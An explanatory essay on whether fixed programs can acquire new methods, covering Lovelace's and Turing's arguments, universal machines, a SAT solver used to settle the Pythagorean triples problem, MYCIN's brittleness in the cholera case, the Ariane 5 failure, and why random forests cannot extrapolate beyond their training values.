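# Can fixed programs acquire methods outside their design scope?

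## What would it mean for a fixed program to acquire a new method?

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out. In most software, the instructions stay the same from one run to the next, even when the input changes. Since the 1840s, people have disagreed about whether such a program can do only what its makers put into it. Those who think it can do more argue that the machine can gain new abilities while its instructions stay the same.

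People in this dispute often conflate whether a program can handle tasks that nobody planned for with whether it can come to solve problems by a procedure it did not have before. A program that handles unplanned tasks has not necessarily acquired a new method. A pocket calculator, for example, can help with a tax return or a knitting pattern without any change in how it multiplies.

A fixed program is one whose instructions do not change while it runs, although its stored data may. A system's design scope is the set of tasks and conditions its makers had in mind when they built it. A method is a repeatable procedure that solves a whole class of problems, such as long division, as opposed to a single answer, such as the fact that 84 divided by 12 is 7.

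### Programs, data and models

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) compared the digital computer to a clerk who calculates from a book of rules and has no authority to depart from them. In the machine, a "table of instructions" takes the place of the book. One of his sample instructions is the ten-digit number 6809430217, which makes the machine add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and leave the result in 4302. The final 17 is the code for this operation. The instruction is part of the program and the two numbers are data, but the machine keeps them all as digits in the same store.

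Instructions can also depend on data. In another of Turing's examples, the machine jumps to a different part of the table if a certain position contains 0, and otherwise continues in order. The same table can therefore produce very different behaviour when the data differ.

Suppose a post office has records of a thousand past parcels and wants to predict from a parcel's weight whether it will arrive late. A program tests every whole-kilogram cut-off from 1 to 30 against the records and keeps the one with the fewest errors, say 12. This program is a learning algorithm, a procedure that turns data into a trained model. The model here is the number 12. A second program compares each new parcel's weight with the stored number and prints "late" if the parcel is heavier. This program is the inference procedure, which uses a trained model to turn an input into an output. Training time is when the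 learning algorithm sets the model's contents, and run time is when the model is used afterwards. Larger systems differ mainly in what they store. A random forest stores many branching trees of questions, and a neural network stores many numbers, called weights, which engineers often freeze (hold constant) after training.

The learning algorithm set the cut-off at 12, but a person decided that the model would be a single cut-off between 1 and 30, so the algorithm can learn only thirty rules. Those rules are its hypothesis space, the set of all rules that it can represent and therefore could learn. If the late parcels are actually the ones that people post on Fridays, the algorithm cannot learn that rule, however many records it gets.

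### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The classic statement that machines do only what people order them to do comes from Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843), her commentary on Luigi Menabrea's account of the Analytical Engine. Charles Babbage planned the engine as a mechanical, general-purpose calculator controlled by punched cards, like a Jacquard loom, but nobody finished building it. Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate mathematical truths.

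Lovelace accepted that the engine could produce new results, but she objected that it could not supply its own operation cards. She thought users needed to know only the series of operations, not the results, and that the engine might have an almost incalculable value in calculations too long for people to finish. She even imagined users inventing arbitrary laws for series and obtaining numbers they would not otherwise have thought of, though she ranked this as "philosophical amusement". In her longest worked example, the engine computes the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions important in analysis. Twenty-five operation cards are enough, however far along the sequence one goes.

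Turing gave several answers to Lovelace, some stronger than others. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark does not rule out a machine that learns, and that she only lacked evidence of one. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any other machine of the same broad type. If any of those machines can originate something, the engine could have too, but the argument depends on whether any of them can. To the variant that a machine can never do anything "really new", he answered that no one can be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". This answer treats people and machines alike, but it does not show that either originates anything.

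Turing then took up what he considered a better variant of the objection, that machines never take us by surprise. He reported that they often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly. He thought the objection rested on the fallacy that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. He was right that this is a fallacy, but Lovelace had not committed it. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* treats the change from "originate" to "surprise" as a translation that loses something. An example that Turing's paper offers for another purpose shows that a program can surprise people without originating its method. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to untried numbers by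 studying earlier ones. An onlooker would find the program unpredictable, even though its method was entirely Turing's.

Turing's better reply to Lovelace comes in the closing pages of his paper, on learning machines. He thought it would be slow to write the program for an adult mind by hand. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate some sixty people would need fifty years. He proposed writing a simpler "child programme" and educating it. The teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Lovelace said that we must *know how* to order the performance, and a teacher who corrects mistakes without knowing what procedure results does not know how to order it. This reply addresses how the procedure got into the machine, which the reply about surprise does not. A defender of Lovelace can still answer that the makers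 ordered the learning, and so indirectly ordered its results. But that answer removes most of the objection's content, since by the same reasoning a school would originate everything its pupils go on to discover.

### Rules that change under rules that do not

Turing asked how a machine can learn if its rules of operation never change. Those rules should describe completely how the machine will react, whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes, so they must be fixed. Turing agreed that they are "quite time-invariant". He answered that learning changes other rules, which are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

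His general account of computers allows a more exact version. He classed them as discrete-state machines, which move in jumps from one definite state to another, and for any such machine a table gives the next state from the present state and the input:

next state = F(present state, input)

F is permanent. The state of a computer, though, includes everything in its store, and part of the store may hold something that F uses as a rule. Call that part r and the rest of the store w. Then

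next (r, w) = F(present (r, w), input)

As long as r stays the same, the machine responds to inputs in one fixed way. When an input leads F to change r, the machine responds differently from then on, but F itself does not change.

The post office can serve again. Suppose that it drops the old records and lets a program learn on the job with two permanent instructions. Print "late" if the parcel weighs more than the stored number. When a prediction proves wrong, move the stored number by one kilogram, down after a missed late parcel and up after a false alarm. The stored number is 12. A parcel of 11.5 kilograms comes in, the program prints "on time", and the parcel arrives late. The stored number drops to 11. Next day another parcel of 11.5 kilograms comes in and the program prints "late". The instructions and the input were the same on both days and the answer was different. "Over 12 is late"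 was the ephemeral rule. Statutes come and go in much this way under a Constitution that lays down how Congress passes and repeals them. (It also lays down how to amend the Constitution, so the parallel stretches further than Turing needed.)

A program whose instructions never change may therefore still acquire something, but Turing's solution does not prove that it acquires methods. Moving a cut-off from 12 to 11 changes a rule, but the procedure is still to compare a weight with a number. How much of a method r can hold depends on how F reads it. r can hold a threshold if F reads it as a single number, or a whole procedure if F reads it as a list of instructions.

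### The universal machine

Turing had described a machine of the latter kind in 1936. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of what to do in each situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes one that adds two whole numbers. It represents a number n by a row of n + 1 ones, so for 3 + 4 the tape starts with four ones, a zero and five ones. The head erases the leftmost one, changes the zero to a one, then erases another one from the left. This leaves eight ones, which represent 7. The table has four working states and can add any two numbers, so it contains a method in the full sense. Given three numbers, the machine adds the first two and halts. The encyclopedia's machine for sums of more than two numbers has a different table, with six states.

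A universal machine also has one fixed table, but that table makes it read another machine's table from the tape and do what that machine would have done. Turing divided the tape into two regions. One holds a description of the machine to imitate, encoded in letters, so that its third state is written DAAA. The other holds a running record of that machine's tape, head position and state. The universal machine takes the latest entry in the record, searches the description for the matching instruction, writes the next entry with the change the instruction specifies, and repeats. It adds when the tape holds the addition table and does something else when the tape holds a different one, while its own table stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* connects this to modern computing, where programs are a form of data for other programs to manipulate, and compares the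 universal machine to software that simulates one computer on another.

According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. If so, a single fixed program can compute whatever any program can, given the right data and enough time and storage. Some problems are beyond every program, including programs that rewrite themselves. The fixed program could also simulate a self-rewriting one, with all the rewriting taking place in the fixed program's data. Whether a system counts as fixed therefore depends on where one draws its boundary, and anyone who says that "the program did not change" should specify which part stayed the same.

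Computability theory doesn't explain where a method comes from. The addition table is on the tape because somebody worked it out and put it there. Turing wrote that a universal computer "must be programmed afresh for each new machine" that people want it to mimic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that computability concerns what a machine can compute, not how. Two tables that give the same answers count as equivalent, even if one uses a clever method and the other tries every possibility.

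### Old and new tasks, old and new methods

A task and a method can each be old or new, which gives four cases. Software ordinarily applies an old method to an old task. Babbage, for example, intended his earlier Difference Engine for nautical and astronomical tables. Lovelace remarked that it could do nothing but add, so another table of the same sort meant more additions.

An old method may work for a new task. Lovelace described how three operation cards, used repeatedly, would do the work of 330 in eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations. An astronomer might have those cards made to calculate the moon's orbit, and a grain merchant might then use the same cards for the new task of working out a blend. Her more famous suggestion is less clear-cut. She wrote that the engine might compose music if someone could express the relations of harmony in a suitable form. The engine would still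 use its old basic operations, but composing would need its own cards, so a person would have to supply a new method.

A program could acquire a new method for a task it can already do. Turing illustrated searching with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first attempt. Someone who notices that the answer must be a perfect square has only seven candidates to test and finds it on the second. A program that began by counting and later tested only squares would have acquired a new method, but its answer would not reveal the change, because it would print 81 either way.

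If a chess program were given a list of a school's teachers and rooms and produced a working procedure for making timetables, it would have met a new task with a new method. People who deny that software can go beyond its design usually have this kind of case in mind. It is also the hardest case to establish, because it requires showing both that the makers had not foreseen the task and that the procedure was not already in the program. The AI researcher François Chollet's term "developer-aware generalisation" refers to coping with situations that neither a system nor its makers had met or foreseen. It requires the task to be new but does not specify whether the method must be.

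### Where a method can come from

If a system uses a method that it did not use before, there are five places to look for the origin.

1. The programmer wrote it. Lovelace's twenty-five cards for the Bernoulli numbers are an example: the engine would have produced numbers that she had never calculated, by a procedure that she had set out in full.
2. Training put it into the model. Turing experimented with a child machine in which a punishment made the actions just before it less likely and a reward made them more likely. He noted how little gets through in this way, since the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In 1948 he had also sketched nets of simple logical components that training would bring to a desired function.
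3. It arrived in the input at run time. The universal machine gets addition from its tape. Someone who types a recipe into a language model, a neural network that continues text, supplies a method in much the same way.
4. The system wrote the procedure for itself and stored it as data. Turing imagined a reasoning machine with maxims about which method to prefer, some from an authority and others "produced by the machine itself".
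5. The system changed its own code or weights. Turing expected machines to observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their programs accordingly, and he thought this a prospect for the near future. Such a change reaches the instructions themselves, where a stored note only gives them something new to read.

Actual cases mix these, as when a program gets part of a procedure from its input and works out the rest. Four tests help sort the cases.

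To tell whether a program has acquired a new method, we need to know whether the method was already present. The engine Lovelace described could switch from one process to another when a specified condition arose. In her program for computing Bernoulli numbers, it does so at the seventh operation, taking one course if the result is zero and another if it is not. Both courses were on the punched cards from the start, so the switch adds no new method, though an onlooker might think it does. When a trained network does better after a hint, it is similarly unclear whether the hint supplied a method or selected one the network already had from training.

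Whether a fixed program has acquired a new method depends partly on who supplied the method. If the instructions for a test spell out the procedure, a good result shows that the system can carry out a procedure somebody else found.

An acquired method should work on new cases. A system that has stored "81" can answer only Turing's puzzle. The stored answer is useless for finding a number between 200 and 1,000 that equals the *cube* of the sum of its digits, but a system that tests only cubes finds 512 on its third try.

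Persistence is a matter of degree, which depends on how long a method lasts and what it takes to remove it. The universal machine can no longer add if someone erases the addition table from its tape. The post office's cut-off lasts until the next wrong prediction. Turing thought that a learned process never gives complete certainty of result, since a machine could not unlearn one that did.

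## What happens when a fixed program is used outside the setting it was written for?

People often use programs for jobs the programmers never had in mind. Sometimes the program does the new job perfectly, and sometimes it gives a wrong answer that looks just like its right ones.

### A solver and an unfamiliar problem

A satisfiability solver does one very general job. It takes a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that meet every condition at once. If no such values exist, it can prove that. Engineers use these solvers to check hardware designs.

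Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used two solvers to determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for a solution, and the best colouring anyone had found stopped at 7,664. Heule and colleagues proved that a valid colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

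The solvers contained nothing about squares or colours, so a person had to translate the question. Each number gets a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple then gives two conditions. For 3, 4 and 5 they are

x₃ or x₄ or x₅

(not x₃) or (not x₄) or (not x₅)

The upper line rules out three blue numbers and the lower line rules out three red ones. A 19-line program wrote out all the conditions. The numbers up to 7,825 give 18,944 conditions on 6,494 variables. The remaining numbers need no variable because they belong to no triple.

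There are 2 to the power 7,825 possible colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits, so no computer can try them all. A typical solver guesses a value and works out what follows. For example, if 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple. When its guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver goes back and stores a new condition that excludes them. It therefore collects facts about the problem as it runs, but it uses them by the same procedure throughout.

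The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a separate program checked. People can at least follow why the colouring fails at 7,825. In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, while 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't have either colour.

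This is an old method applied to a new task. Besides translating the problem, people fixed the colour of the number 2,520 in advance, since swapping red and blue throughout changes nothing. They also adjusted by hand the constants that one solver, march_cc, uses to divide a problem into parts. Heule and colleagues estimated that the work would have taken about 300,000 processor hours with the standard constants, and it took 35,000 with the new ones. The other solver, Glucose, solved the million parts with its standard settings, so it is the clearer example of a program that succeeded outside its makers' plans.

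Glucose could do this because its procedure is correct whatever the variables stand for. It needs only a properly written list of conditions, which the 19-line program supplied. The person who encoded the question was responsible for making the list match it. If that person had left out some triples, Glucose would have correctly answered a different question.

### How MYCIN arrived at its advice

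MYCIN was an expert system, a program meant to give advice at the level of a human specialist. A group at Stanford developed it in the 1970s to help doctors treat meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its two main parts, a knowledge base of if-then rules and an inference engine that applies them. The engine contained no medical knowledge. The group later reused the engine, under the name EMYCIN, to give advice in other areas of medicine and in engineering, with new rules that people supplied. Like a satisfiability solver, the engine could be applied to problems from different fields, but MYCIN as a whole was limited to what its medical rules covered.

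Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives rule 36 as a typical rule. If an organism tests negative on a dye test called the Gram stain, is rod-shaped, and is anaerobic, meaning that it grows without oxygen, then there is "suggestive evidence" that it belongs to a group called bacteroides. This conclusion has a certainty factor of 0.6, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

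MYCIN works backwards from what it needs to establish. To identify an organism, it retrieves every rule whose conclusion concerns identity, including rule 36, and compares the conditions with its stored facts. If a fact is missing, it looks for other rules that could establish it. If these fail, it prompts the doctor for it. Suppose the doctor is certain about the stain and the shape but gives the lack of oxygen a certainty of only 0.8. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three values, 0.8, and multiplies it by rule 36's own certainty, 0.6. This gives 0.48 in favour of bacteroides, which MYCIN combines with the evidence from other rules.

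If bacteroides stays on the list of likely organisms, another rule lists drugs to treat it. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives this as Rule 60, whose only condition is that the organism is bacteroides. Of the rule's five drugs, clindamycin and chloramphenicol each have a weight of 0.99, and the other three have weights between 0.27 and 0.57. Rule 145 then removes clindamycin, among other drugs, if the patient has meningitis. MYCIN could therefore handle an exception when somebody had anticipated it and written a rule for it.

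MYCIN's rules worked well on the cases they were written for. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, reported that the program scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. These evaluations were on paper. MYCIN's developers had intended to test it on hospital wards but never did, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the project's book.

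### The cholera case

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, described a demonstration in which MYCIN was told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. It recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and MYCIN recommended nothing to replace it. No patient was at risk in the demonstration. Intestinal infections were outside MYCIN's intended scope, but it accepted the entry and printed its recommendation as usual.

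MYCIN's variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for illness or death. McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge* (1984) adds that MYCIN did not predict what a treatment would do to a patient. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered the effects of each treatment, but only their conclusions went into the program, so it could not count a patient's death against a recommendation.

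McCarthy called such systems "brittle". He meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers contemplated, and that they "usually don't recognize their own limitations". A program can have one of these faults without the other. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and MYCIN answered the names of new bacteria with "unrecognized response". That made it hard to extend, but the doctor could at least see that it had nothing to offer, whereas its answer about cholera gave no such sign.

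McCarthy did not conclude that MYCIN was useless, since a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for a treatment. When asked afterwards whether MYCIN needed common sense of its own, he said it wasn't clear, because the physician was supposed to supply it. A brittle program can be safe enough if someone who understands its limits reads every answer before acting on it.

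### The loss of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. No one could have corrected its computers during the flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's movements and sends them to the main computer for steering. One part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could quickly restart a countdown that was interrupted late. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it anyway, and the board presumed they did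 so because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

The alignment code calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit format to a signed 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number could not get near that limit in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 took a different path, on which horizontal speed built up five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, the number became too large to convert.

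The conversion produced an error, and the unit was programmed to report any error and shut down. The rocket's backup unit ran the same program and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit's last output was a diagnostic code, and the main computer treated part of it as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow, its boosters tore away, and its self-destruct system destroyed it as designed.

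Two assumptions that had held on Ariane 4 failed in succession. The alignment code depended on horizontal speed building up slowly, and the steering program depended on every number from the reference unit being a measurement. When the first assumption failed, the unit detected the error and stopped, so the alignment code did not itself produce a wrong answer. The steering program then produced one because it could not tell the unit's diagnostic code from a measurement.

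### What a rule leaves out

MYCIN and the Ariane software failed for the same underlying reason. Take a rule of the form

if A, then B

and suppose that B follows from A only while a background condition C also holds. The complete rule would be

if A and C, then B

The rule "if A, then B" is easier to write and faster to run than "if A and C, then B", and it gives the same answers as long as C is true. When C is false, the short rule still gives B whenever A is true, which is why a brittle program tends to give a wrong answer instead of none. In Ariane's software, C was that the horizontal value fit within 16 bits. In MYCIN's treatment rules, C included the patient living long enough for the drug to work. Neither program checked C, so each behaved the same way whether C was true or false.

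Experts often leave C out because they have compressed a longer line of thought. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that a MYCIN rule leading from A to B might stand for a chain with two intermediate steps. If doctors did not routinely measure those steps, they didn't matter in practice, and the rule left them out. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a Stanford study of MYCIN, similarly argues that such rules rest on underlying models of disease, and that anyone who wants to justify a rule has to go back to those models.

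The format also did not show whether a rule would hold in other settings. *Major Lessons* observes that it did not distinguish a definition (all *E. coli* bacteria are Gram-negative rods) from a chance association (left-handed people had caught *E. coli* more often at one hospital). The engine would apply both in the same way at any other hospital, where the definition would still hold but the association might not.

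It is hard to write C into the rule because C is rarely one condition. It is an open-ended list, and people often discover an item on it only when that item fails. Turing's 1950 paper gives the example of a driver who follows the rule of stopping at a red light and going at a green one. A fault could make both lights appear together. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it could cause some further difficulty later. Turing agreed that it seems impossible to provide rules of conduct for every eventuality, even those that arise from traffic lights.

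Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body reacts, as when someone squeaks if pinched. He used this distinction to reject some people's argument that human beings cannot be machines because no complete set of rules of conduct governs what they do. Drivers have no complete rulebook, but laws of behaviour may still govern their brains. The same distinction limits what we can conclude about software from brittleness. MYCIN's makers wrote rules of conduct directly into it. Another program's fixed instructions might work at a lower level, and its conduct might then not follow any list that a person had written.

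In *Rules* (2022), the historian Lorraine Daston distinguishes "thick" rules from "thin" ones. Thick rules come with examples, warnings and exceptions, and leave room for the judgement of whoever applies them. Thin rules, which include computer algorithms, leave no such room, so they suit a world stable enough for their makers to foresee the cases. "Bake for 25 minutes at 180 degrees" is a thin rule. It becomes a thick one if the cookery book also explains how the crust should look, how damp weather affects the dough and when to ignore the stated time.

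A rule's thickness depends on its reader as well as its wording. MYCIN's designers could attach a written justification and literature references to a rule, and the program could print them for a doctor, but its engine did not use them. A doctor who read the justification might notice that it did not fit the patient, so the same rule was thicker for the doctor than for the program.

### Adding rules and common sense

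The most direct remedy is to write the missing rule. MYCIN's designers had made this easy by keeping the rules separate, and the collection grew from 200 in the mid-1970s to almost 500 by 1978. Adding a rule that cholera patients need fluids would have fixed the cholera case but left every other omission in place. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that its authors were always tempted to add more rules before reconsidering the whole framework, and so would be slow to find the framework's basic limits.

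McCarthy doubted that rules of this kind could express common sense at all, because each rule contains a fact only as part of a particular procedure. His example was the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. People can use this fact to make, avoid or explain a noise, or to predict that a dog will bark if an intruder steps on gravel. In a system like MYCIN, each use would need its own rule. The cholera case also involves two simultaneous processes, since the patient loses fluid while the antibiotic kills the bacteria. McCarthy called finding a convenient way to express knowledge about simultaneous events a major unsolved problem.

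McCarthy also worked on rules with open-ended exceptions. In ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, but people do withdraw conclusions when they learn more. McCarthy's *Common Sense Reasoning* (1984) gives the example of someone who plans to ask him for a ride because he has a car, then drops the plan on learning that the car is being repaired. His technique of circumscription lets a program assume that things are normal unless it is told otherwise. A program can conclude that a bird flies, then withdraw the conclusion on learning that the bird is a penguin. People can add further exceptions without editing the original rule.

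This makes exceptions much easier to add, but someone still has to find them. If nobody has entered the fact that penguins can't fly, the program will conclude that a penguin flies. McCarthy acknowledged this, calling the results conjectures that later facts may overturn. In the cholera example, the program would treat the case as normal unless it had, or could infer, the fact that the patient was likely to die before the treatment ended.

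In 1984 Douglas Lenat, who had earlier written the discovery programs AM and Eurisko, started Cyc, a project in which people wrote down everyday facts too obvious to appear in textbooks. Lenat and his colleagues presented it as a cure for brittleness. When a program's specialised rules did not cover a problem, it would use general knowledge or analogies with distant subjects. Many programs could use the same facts, so people would need to write them only once.

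Over the following decades the collection grew to millions of statements. Cyc's designers found that few of these hold everywhere, so they divided them into contexts, each with its own assumptions. A statement about how people travel can then hold in a present-day context but not in a medieval one. This records part of C, which MYCIN's rules did not. The program still has to select the right context for a new case, and it can fail for the same reason as before if the case differs from the context in a way nobody recorded. Cyc could reduce the number of omissions, but it gave no assurance that a particular case was free of them.

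### Learning the exceptions

Perhaps a program could discover exceptions from its own mistakes, as John Holland proposed in *Escaping Brittleness* (1986). In his classifier systems, the engine stays fixed, as in MYCIN, but the rules are data that the engine can score and replace.

Each rule has a condition written in the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit. At a post office, for example, a three-digit input could show whether a parcel is heavy, whether it is going abroad and whether it was posted on a Friday. The condition 1## would match every heavy parcel, while 1#1 would match only those posted on a Friday. Rules that match an input compete by bidding, and a rule bids more if it has been useful before and if its condition is more specific. The winners pass their bids to the earlier rules that enabled them to act, and receive a reward if the outcome is good. In this way, a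 rule that acts early in a successful sequence eventually gets credit for it.

The system also makes new rules by recombining strong ones. For example, it can cut the conditions 1#0 and #11 after the first symbol and swap the remainders to get 111 and ##0. Useful new rules gain strength, and the others disappear. General rules can handle ordinary cases while more specific rules outbid them in exceptional ones, so the system can acquire an exception that no programmer foresaw.

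This is an advance on MYCIN, but it needs feedback, which usually comes after a failure. A post office can tolerate misjudging a few hundred parcels, but Ariane 5's software first encountered the unfamiliar speeds on the rocket's maiden flight, and the resulting failure destroyed the rocket. Simulation could have provided that experience before launch, but only if someone had included the new flight path.

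The system's hypothesis space is also limited, since no string of those three digits can represent a strike at the depot. McCarthy described the same problem in Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned the best values for a set of numerical parameters. Some desirable behaviour depended on recognising a kind of strategic situation, and no setting of the parameters produced it. Later methods learn far richer rules from data, but they can also fail outside the range of that data, as a random forest can when given values larger than any in its training records.

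### Checking whether an input is in scope

If nobody can list every exception, the makers could at least have the program detect unfamiliar cases and stop or ask for help. Some of these checks are easy. The post office could reject any parcel weight below zero or above 30 kilograms. MYCIN checked names against a list of known organisms, so it answered the names of new bacteria with "unrecognized response".

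Cholera passed that check because the name of the bacterium was on the list. A program can also accept an impossible combination of inputs when each is valid on its own. *Major Lessons* reports that McCarthy "maliciously" told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus, came from a male patient. MYCIN accepted this even though it had a rule for concluding that male patients were not pregnant, because nobody had connected that rule to the possible sources of a sample.

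According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, Ariane's engineers identified seven variables that might cause a conversion error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For horizontal speed, that assumption was wrong on Ariane 5, and because the engineers had relied on it, there was no check to catch the error.

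Detecting an error helps only if the program then responds sensibly. The Ariane unit detected its error, but the prescribed response destroyed the rocket. Its designers had prepared for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to switch off the broken unit and use the spare, but a software mistake affects both units at once. The board recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best estimates, and that engineers should switch off the alignment function after lift-off.

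Its broader recommendations were that engineers should identify every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives and compare these assumptions with the equipment's stated restrictions. The specification for the reference unit had stated no such restrictions, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of it. A ground test with simulated signals from the new flight path would have exposed the fault. This kind of review works well when engineers know that they are moving a program to a new setting and can describe the difference. It gives less protection against a change that nobody notices, since all the inputs may stay within their usual ranges while the answers become wrong. A strike at the depot, for example, would not change the weight of a parcel, so checking the weights would not reveal it.

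### Language models and altered problems

Nobody writes a language model's rules by hand, so it need not fail as MYCIN did. One way to look for similar failures is to change a familiar problem so that the usual solution no longer works. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues did this with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection of competition mathematics, making two altered versions of each. The original method still worked on the simple version, but the hard version needed a different method despite only a slight change in wording.

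A made-up example shows the difference. Five people can sit in a row in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and the same method gives the correct number for six people, 720. But if we add the short condition that two of the five people refuse to sit together, the method still gives 120, while the right answer is 72.

On the hard versions, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.49 percentage points lower than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes applied a learned technique without checking whether it suited the altered problem. MYCIN did something similar with cholera when it applied its usual procedure to a case that looked familiar and gave an answer that didn't indicate any problem.

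This error accounts for only part of the drop, because many of the hard versions were more difficult in themselves, and a student who had never seen the originals might also have done worse on them. Both models still solved most of the altered problems, which they could not have done by repeating the original solutions. Much stronger models have since replaced these early reasoning models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models make the mistake. But they do show that a system can pick up the habit of using a method outside its proper conditions from training, even when no programmer has left out a condition.

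## Why can a trained random forest not take up a new way of drawing inferences?

MYCIN combined a fixed engine with rules that people wrote. A random forest also has a fixed engine, but a learning algorithm produces its rules from data. Forests are a useful test case because we can list exactly what training sets in them and what it leaves unchanged. A trained forest can never come to draw inferences by a procedure other than the one its programmers gave it, but the most obvious argument for this would apply equally to far more flexible systems.

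### How training builds a forest

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each test compares one input, such as a parcel's weight, with a threshold, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf that holds an answer. Single trees tend to make many mistakes, so *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) proposed combining many trees that differ at random.

1. The algorithm draws a bootstrap sample. It picks a record at random from the training data, puts it back and picks again, until the sample is as large as the original data. Some records turn up several times, and about a third do not turn up at all.
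2. At the top of a new tree, it picks a few of the inputs at random and ignores the rest for the moment.
3. It looks for the threshold on one of those inputs that best separates the records, and splits them into two groups there.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on each group, and on the groups within those, until there is nothing left to separate.
5. In each leaf it stores the average answer of the records that ended up there, or the commonest answer if the answers are categories.
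6. It goes back to step 1 and grows another tree, often a hundred or more in all.

*Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) describes the usual rule for finding the "best" in step 3 when the answers are numbers. The rule is to try the midpoints between neighbouring records and choose the one that leaves the answers on each side varying least.

The inference procedure for a new input starts at the top of a tree and follows the branch that each test indicates until it reaches a leaf. The program does this for every tree, then averages the leaf values or, when predicting a category, takes the answer that most trees give.

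Combining the trees works well because they make different mistakes. On one of Breiman's data sets, which involves identifying letters of the alphabet from 16 measurements, individual trees were wrong 19.8 per cent of the time, while a forest of 100 trees was wrong 3.5 per cent.

### Above the largest training value

Suppose the training data are the whole numbers x from 0 to 10, each paired with y = 2x. With only one input, the random choice in step 2 makes no difference. Consider first a single tree grown on all eleven records. Before any split, the squared differences between the y values and their average add up to 440. Splitting at x = 0.5 would reduce the total to 330, and splitting at 5.5 reduces it to 110, so the algorithm splits at 5.5 (it could also have chosen 4.5, which gives the same total). It keeps splitting until each leaf holds one record. The rightmost leaf covers any x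 above 9.5 and holds the value 20.

If someone now enters x = 15, the value is above 5.5 and every later threshold on the path, so the program ends in the last leaf and prints 20. The right answer is 30. The program would also print 20 for x = 1,000,000.

A forest does slightly worse than this tree. A bootstrap sample of eleven records has about a 35 per cent chance of missing the record for x = 10, in which case the highest leaf of the resulting tree holds 18 or less. Over many trees, the average prediction for x = 15 is about 19. Adding trees can't raise it above 20.

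Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, give the general reason. Each leaf holds an average of training answers, and the forest averages the leaves, so its prediction is always a weighted average of the training answers:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

The weights depend on the input, but they are never negative and always add up to 1, so the average can't be larger than the largest y or smaller than the smallest.

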